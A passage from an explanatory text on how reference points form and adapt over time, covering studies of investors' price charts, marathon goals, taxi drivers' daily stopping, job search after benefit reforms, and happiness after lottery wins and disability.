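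Partial adaptation can also encourage risk-taking after a gain. Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people often gamble more after winning, and Arkes and colleagues suggest that the part of the gain not yet absorbed into the reference point offsets the next loss. But the remaining gain has to be large enough. In the example above, only $2.93 remains to cover a possible loss of $5, so the investor still prefers to sell. In the trading model of *Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion*, the best strategy is to take more risk in shares after large gains or losses than after small ones. The best holding forms a lopsided V, whose slopes depend on how strongly the reference point responds to gains and to losses.

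### Purchase price, current price and the prices between

Studying a single rise or fall cannot show how people combine a longer price history into a reference point. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed 63 price charts, each with three to ten daily prices, to 55 students in Mannheim. The students imagined buying the share on the first day and then going on holiday, where they could watch the price but not trade. They clicked on the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy the next day.

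The answers depended on how the question was worded. In a pretest, Baucells and colleagues asked for a price that was neither a gain nor a loss, and people almost always gave the purchase price. They concluded that the words "gain" and "loss" had led people to do bookkeeping instead of reporting their feelings. Another version of *Reference Point Formation Over Time* also reports that the results depend on the question asked.

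Many of the charts formed pairs that differed in only one feature. For example, the series 250, 200, 150, 200 and 150, 200, 250, 200 have the same current, highest, lowest and average price, but their purchase prices differ by €100. The average answers were €235 and €182, so about half of this difference carried over to the reference point. A €100 difference in the current price alone changed the answer by about €23. Across all the charts, the purchase price had a weight of roughly 50%, the current price 30%, and the prices between them 20% combined.

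The peak had little influence. Raising it by €30 to €50 while holding the other features constant added between €1 and €4, and in three of the five pairs the difference could have been due to chance. The lowest price had no clear effect. But in a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, people decided each period whether to sell an asset whose price moved randomly, and they were most willing to sell when the price was at its highest point so far. Gneezy inferred that the peak was their reference point. However, a price at its peak is also at or above the purchase price and the average, so people who used either of those as their reference point might have sold at the same moment. The matched charts are better evidence because they separate these possibilities.

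Arkes and colleagues point out that adapting faster to gains than to losses would pull the reference point towards past peaks. At the speeds from the Ohio questionnaire, a share that rises from $30 to $40 and returns to $30 leaves the reference point at about $34.10. If the reference point moved 56% of the way to the new price after both the rise and the fall, it would end at about $32.50.

The charts also suggest an asymmetry between gains and losses. When the price stayed at 200 for three days, the average answer was €202.22. A temporary rise to 250 added €6.11, while a temporary fall to 150 subtracted €4.15. Thinking in ratios cannot explain this, because the ratio of 200 to 150 is larger than the ratio of 250 to 200. This is cleaner evidence of asymmetry than the selling prices, but the difference is only about €2, and Baucells and colleagues do not test whether it might be due to chance.

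The weights also differed widely between students. For 16 of the students, the purchase price had an average weight of 80%. For 8 others, the current price had a weight of 60%. Another 30 mixed the purchase price, the current price and the average, and one student fitted none of these groups.

### Why these reference prices are not recursive

Baucells and colleagues turned the weights into a formula by borrowing a curve from research on how people weigh probabilities:

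w(p) = exp[−1.07 × (−ln p)^0.25]

With n prices, the current price has a weight of w(1/n), the latest two together have w(2/n), and so on back to the purchase price. The function w is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle, so the purchase price and the current price have the most weight.

Suppose an investor buys at 100 and the price falls to 90. The current price has a weight of 37.67%, and the reference point is 96.23. A recursive rule with a speed of 0.3767 gives the same figure. The two rules separate when the price rises to 110:

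| Rule | Weight on 100 | Weight on 90 | Weight on 110 | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baucells and colleagues | 57% | 9% | 33% | 102.43 |
| Recursive | 39% | 23% | 38% | 101.42 |

With each new price, the recursive rule reduces the weight of every earlier price by the same proportion. The other formula preserves most of the weight on the purchase price and takes the new price's weight mainly from the previous price. The results differ by only 1 after three prices, but the gap can grow. After ten prices, the purchase price has a weight of 46% in the formula, compared with 1.4% under the recursive rule. If the share had cost 100 and then stayed at 110 for nine days, the reference point would be 105.4 with the formula and 109.9 with the recursive rule.

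Unlike a recursive rule, the formula also allows two investors with the same reference point to have different ones after they see the same new price. A second investor who bought at 96.23 and has seen no price change has the same reference point as the first. If the price then reaches 110, the formula moves the first investor's reference point to 102.43 and the second's to 100.84, because their price histories differ.

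Pairs of charts with the same intermediate prices in a different order provide a more direct test. In one pair, a temporary rise from 200 to 250 came either one day or three days before the end. At a speed of 0.3767, a recursive rule predicts a reference point about €7 higher for the more recent rise. Baucells and colleagues found no significant difference in this pair or in three of the other four. In the remaining pair, the older prices mattered more. The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), also reports that the weights on intermediate prices do not decay, and concludes that reference prices are not recursive. Its simple formula predicted reference points reasonably well in data not used to fit it.

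Averaging across people might explain part of this pattern. If some people have a speed of 0 and the rest have a speed of 1, each person follows a recursive rule, but their average puts all the weight on the first and last prices. The 24 students who relied mainly on the first or last price roughly fit this description, but the 30 who mixed several prices do not.

The display may also have increased the influence of the purchase price on students' reference points. Students saw each series unfold in a few seconds and answered with the whole chart in front of them, including the first day's price. An investor who lives through the same prices over several months has to keep a reference point in mind from one day to the next, and may not remember exactly what the share cost.

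## Goals, past income and adaptation over months and years

A reference point can also be a result a person has not yet achieved. Heath et al. (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argued that a goal divides outcomes into gains and losses, and that loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity apply relative to it.

One of their problems, which *Reference dependence* also uses, concerns Sally and Trish, who usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish sets a goal of 39, and both stop, exhausted, at 35. If the reference point is their usual 25, each has gained 10, which is worth 7.6 on the 1992 value function. If it is their goal, Sally is 4 ahead (+3.4) and Trish is 4 short (−7.6), so Sally should be pleased and Trish upset, even though they did the same number.

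The curve also predicts when people will make an effort. For example, if a runner wants to finish a marathon in four hours, her gains and losses can be measured in minutes from that goal. Running a minute faster is then worth 1.5 if she is on course for 4:10, 2.25 if on course for 4:01, and 1 if on course for exactly 4:00. Runners should therefore push hardest when they are just short of the goal and ease off once they are sure of it, so finishing times should cluster just under the goal.

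Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences: Evidence from Marathon Runners*, found such clusters at round numbers in 9,789,093 finishing times. Part of the clustering came from runners changing their effort near the finish line. Allen and colleagues ruled out explanations based on rewards such as qualifying for the Boston Marathon, the influence of other runners, and official pacesetters. Loss aversion may not fully explain the clustering, because runners' satisfaction also jumps at the goal, whereas the value function only becomes steeper there.

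### Goals that are not expectations

The marathon times suggest that runners use goals rather than expectations as reference points. Because runners' abilities vary, realistic forecasts would be scattered over times like 3:57 and 4:04 instead of concentrated at 4:00. But a runner who plans to finish in four hours also comes to expect it, so the marathon times don't fully separate goals from expectations.

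Goals and expectations are easier to separate when the goal comes from outside the job. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many treated the cash they needed that day as their earnings target. A household bill can raise that need without changing what a driver expects to earn. They conjecture that the target is a personal rule that keeps drivers from giving up early in an exhausting job.

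Results from World Cup ski jumping suggest that a benchmark also has to be visible. Only the best 30 jumpers in the first round reach the second. Until 2017 the top ten athletes skipped qualification, so the jumper listed 20th in qualification was really 30th. Since then everyone has had to qualify, and the listed rank is the real one. In the three seasons after the change, jumpers ranked 30th reached the second round about 30 percentage points more often than those ranked 31st. In the three seasons before it, the gap was 7.5 points and could have been due to chance. Jumpers knew their real rank in both periods and should have had the same expectations, so expectations alone cannot explain why the gap grew. The evidence that it grew is moderate, because estimates from a wider range of ranks put the increase at 18 to 22 points, at the edge of statistical significance.

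### How aspirations follow results

Richard Cyert and James March proposed a rule for moving goals in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. A firm's new aspiration is a weighted sum of its old aspiration A, its own latest result P, and the latest result C of comparable firms:

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1), where the weights add up to 1

Suppose a bakery aimed to sell 100 cakes a day and sold 120, while its competitors sold 90. With weights of 0.6 on the old aspiration, 0.3 on the bakery's own sales and 0.1 on its competitors' sales, the new aspiration is 60 + 36 + 9 = 105. If sales stay the same, the next aspiration is 108, and it eventually settles at 112.5. Without the competitor term, this would be the recursive rule, and the aspiration would rise to 120.

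The comparison with others therefore keeps adaptation from being complete. The bakery continues to beat its aspiration by 7.5 cakes a day as long as its competitors do worse. If the competitors sold 130, the aspiration would settle at 122.5, and the bakery would fall short of it every day with the same sales.

### Taxi drivers and the last hour's fares

In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues reported that New York taxi drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They proposed that drivers aim for a daily income and go home when they reach it. Farber used records from 2009 to 2013 in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* and concluded instead that drivers tend to work more when earning opportunities improve.

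Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, tested whether a driver's decision to stop work depends on when in the shift the money was earned. They used the 2013 records, which cover about 170 million trips, to estimate the chance that a driver stops after each trip. They compared drivers who had worked equally long, controlling for time, place, weather and each driver's habits. After eight and a half hours, a driver who has earned 10% more than usual, or about $26, is 3% more likely to stop. The increase is 10% if the extra money came in the eighth hour, 5% if it came in the sixth, and about zero if it came in the first three.

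Thakral and Tô explain this with a reference point that adjusts gradually during the day. A fixed daily target cannot explain it, since a dollar counts equally towards the target whenever the driver earns it. Nor can a reference point that adjusts at once, because then no surprise would leave the driver ahead or behind. In their model, the reference point starts at the income a driver usually makes on that day of the week, and after each trip it closes about a sixth of the gap to the income the driver now expects for the whole day. It absorbs around 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four, so a driver with an unexpected $26 is still about $16 ahead of the reference point after one hour but less than $3 ahead after four.

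Under this recursive rule, the reference point moves toward an expectation. The rule differs from the simplest version of Kőszegi and Rabin's lag, in which the reference point is whatever the driver expected one period ago. That version predicts a sharp break between the effects of earnings inside and outside the lag, but the influence of earnings on New York drivers faded gradually.

Fatigue does not seem to explain why drivers stop after high earnings. Thakral and Tô tested this using the speed of nearby taxis, since light traffic raises a driver's earnings without extra effort. The estimates became noisier, but recent earnings still had a strong effect on stopping. Drivers were also not stopping because they expected a slump, since a good hour tends to precede another good one. A shortage of cash is also an unlikely cause, because drivers who owned their taxis, and so had wealth or could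 borrow, reacted more strongly.

Selection is harder to exclude. If tired drivers go home after a bad hour but carry on through a good one, more of the drivers still working after a good hour will be tired and likely to stop soon. Good earnings would then come before stopping even if no driver had a target, and recent earnings could matter most. The gradual fading in the effect of past earnings fits an adapting reference point well, but selection could also produce it.

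### Losing a job in Hungary

Job search by people who have lost their jobs is an example of slower adaptation. In most countries, the rate at which they find work starts high, falls, rises again as benefits are about to run out, and then falls again. DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, explain this pattern by proposing that people compare their current income with their recent income. In their account, a cut in income feels like a loss, so people search hard at first, then search less as they get used to the lower income.

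Their reference point is the average income y over the previous N periods of 15 days:

r(t) = [y(t−1) + y(t−2) + … + y(t−N)] / N

A Hungarian reform of unemployment benefits in November 2005 provided a test. People with a long work record had previously received a constant benefit for 270 days, followed by a lower one. The reform raised the benefit for the first 90 days and cut it for the next 180. Better-paid workers who stayed unemployed for 270 days got about the same total under either system, and the same benefit afterwards. The standard theory of job search therefore predicts that similar people would search equally hard under either system from day 270 onwards, because they face the same future benefits.

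The table shows the effect of a reference point. It uses round numbers instead of the real benefits, a later benefit of 40, and an average over 180 days.

| System | Reference point at day 270 | Loss at day 270 | Loss 90 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 60 for 270 days | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| New: 80 for 90 days, then 50 for 180 days | 50 | 10 | 5 |

People under the old system have more to adapt to and should search harder, until the difference disappears after 180 days. In the records, they found jobs at a higher rate from around day 270, and the two groups had converged by day 360. A general trend is unlikely to be the cause, because the rates barely differed between the two years before the reform.

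The average that best fitted these data reached back 188 days in one version of the model and 167 in another. With a recursive rule, the reference point closed half of the gap in about 35 days, and the fit was slightly better. But that version required a loss aversion of 17 and people who cared almost nothing about the future, so the 35-day estimate is less reliable. The two main versions have a loss aversion of 4.5 to 4.9. They also require considerable impatience, because patient people would save before the benefit cut and soften its effect.

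### Other explanations of the job search

DellaVigna and colleagues compared their model with several others. Models with a reference point fixed at the old wage, or based on what people had expected one period earlier, fitted the data badly. In the standard model, the rate of finding work can fall because the most employable people find jobs first. With three types of worker, this model fitted the first 200 days well but missed the gap after day 270.

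Another version, which let people differ in how strongly they respond to incentives, fit the original data better than the reference-point model. But it implied that the most responsive type would stop looking for work if welfare payments rose by just 10%. It also predicted poorly for people under an earlier benefit schedule, with an error of 111, compared with 81 for the standard model and 53 for the reference-point model. The reference-point model's success on this new data is the best argument for it.

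Two other explanations went untested because the models were too complicated to estimate. One is that people may learn only slowly that jobs are scarce. The other is that people may have commitments such as rent, search hard to avoid giving them up, and search less hard after they have moved somewhere cheaper. This second pattern would look very much like getting used to a lower income.

Rates of finding work are only an indirect sign of effort. DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers*, therefore texted 6,349 unemployed Germans twice a week for 18 weeks to ask how long they had searched the day before. The average was 85 minutes. The same people searched 6.5 minutes longer by the time their benefits ran out, then cut back by 4.9 minutes. People who started jobs in the month their benefits ran out had not noticeably delayed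 their start, so holding on to job offers until then doesn't explain the peak.

The survey also found that search time was nearly the same in the second month (88 minutes) and the sixth (87 minutes), although the rate of finding work fell from 12% to 7% a month. If people were getting used to their lower income, something else must have pushed their effort up. In the model, the approaching end of benefits has this effect.

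In Germany, the estimated reference point averaged income over the past 350 days, about twice as long as in Hungary. A model without a reference point, in which the burden of searching grows by 4% every month, for instance because people get discouraged, fitted the survey even better. Its advantage disappears if the burden stops growing after eight months, and DellaVigna and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how it changes. The fall in effort after benefits run out is good evidence against the standard theory, but either adaptation or discouragement could explain it.

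Estimates of how long reference points take to adjust range from a few hours for a taxi shift to most of a year for household income. These estimates could both be right, because a person may have several reference points that adjust at different speeds. A driver can get used to a lucky fare by the evening and still compare this year's income with last year's.

### Happiness after good and bad events

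Hedonic adaptation is the fading of an event's effect on happiness or life satisfaction. In its best-known study, from 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents within the past year, and 22 others for comparison. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5, and also how much they enjoyed everyday things such as talking with a friend.

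| Group | Happiness now | Happiness before | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.00 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 3.82 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 2.96 | 4.41 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were clearly less happy, although popular accounts often claim their happiness recovered completely. The victims remembered their earlier lives as unusually happy, which suggests that many still compared their present lives with their past ones.

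A single interview cannot show adaptation, because nobody had measured these people's happiness before the event. The winners may have been happier or unhappier than their neighbours all along. The groups were also so small that the study could easily have missed a real half-point difference between winners and the others.

Panel studies solve the first problem by asking the same people every year. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2008) used 20 years of a German panel to follow life satisfaction before and after several events. Satisfaction returned to a level they could not distinguish from the starting point after marriage, divorce and widowhood, but unemployed men showed little adaptation even after several years. Satisfaction often began to change before the event, for example while a spouse was still alive but perhaps already ill. A researcher who uses the last year before the event as the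 baseline can therefore mistake the end of a bad or good period for adaptation.

Researchers disagree more about adaptation to disability. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction dropped considerably and recovered little, and he found much the same in a British panel. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated from the same British panel that people recovered 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability. The estimated speed of adaptation evidently depends on how researchers define disability, how they model its course and whom they follow.

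Lotteries are useful for studying adaptation because chance picks the winners. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and compared players who had the same chance of winning. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the effect showed no sign of fading over that period. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Because the survey began five years after the draw, it did not measure how much of any initial thrill had already worn off.

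### From fading satisfaction to a moved reference point

A moving reference point should produce a specific pattern in these curves. In Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, only the feeling of gain or loss disappears when the reference point catches up, and the ordinary value of what a person has remains. In the earlier example of a thing worth 10, full adaptation shrinks both the loss of 40 and the gain of 20 to 10. DellaVigna and colleagues derive the same split for a lasting cut in income. With their estimated loss aversion of 4.5, a little over four-fifths of the initial drop in utility disappears.

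The lasting satisfaction of Swedish winners is therefore compatible with a reference point that has fully moved. A complete return to the old level of satisfaction after widowhood is harder to explain, unless having a spouse has no ordinary value or something else in life has improved. The lack of recovery among the unemployed men is also puzzling, because their satisfaction should recover at least partly if people get used to a lower income within a year. Perhaps the lost income matters less to them than the lost status and routine, for which they may have a separate reference point that hardly moves.

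Satisfaction can also change while the reference point stays the same. Suppose a woman's income falls from 50 to 40, her satisfaction drops from 8 to 6, and three years later it is back at 8. She may have come to regard 40 as normal. She may also have stopped thinking about money most of the time, or begun to use the scale differently, so that an 8 now means "good, given my circumstances". Or her life may have improved in ways the survey didn't record, such as a cheaper flat or a new partner.

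Better records would help test the last possibility, because researchers could look only at people whose health, household and spending had stayed the same since the event and see whether their satisfaction still recovered. Satisfaction does not always recover when circumstances do. In the German panel, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) found that people who had been unemployed remained somewhat less satisfied on average even after they found new jobs.

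To detect a change in how people use the scale, a survey can ask them to rate the same short description of a stranger's life every year. If the woman gives the stranger a 6 at first and an 8 three years later, her own return to 8 is weak evidence that she has adapted. A survey can also use reminders to test whether she has just stopped thinking about her former income. If she rates her life lower after answering questions about that income, she could still make the old comparison but had not been making it. A reminder should have much less effect on someone whose reference point really has moved to 40.

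Choices are a more direct test because they don't depend on the satisfaction scale. Suppose the woman can choose between a sure income of 45 and an even chance of 40 or 50. On the 1992 value function, if her reference point is still 50, the sure income is worth −9.3 and the gamble −8.5, so she gambles. If her reference point is 40, the sure income is worth 4.1 and the gamble 3.8, so she takes the sure income. A panel study could offer the same people such a choice, with real money at stake, before an income loss, soon after it and years later. This could show whether their reference points moved at the same pace as their satisfaction.
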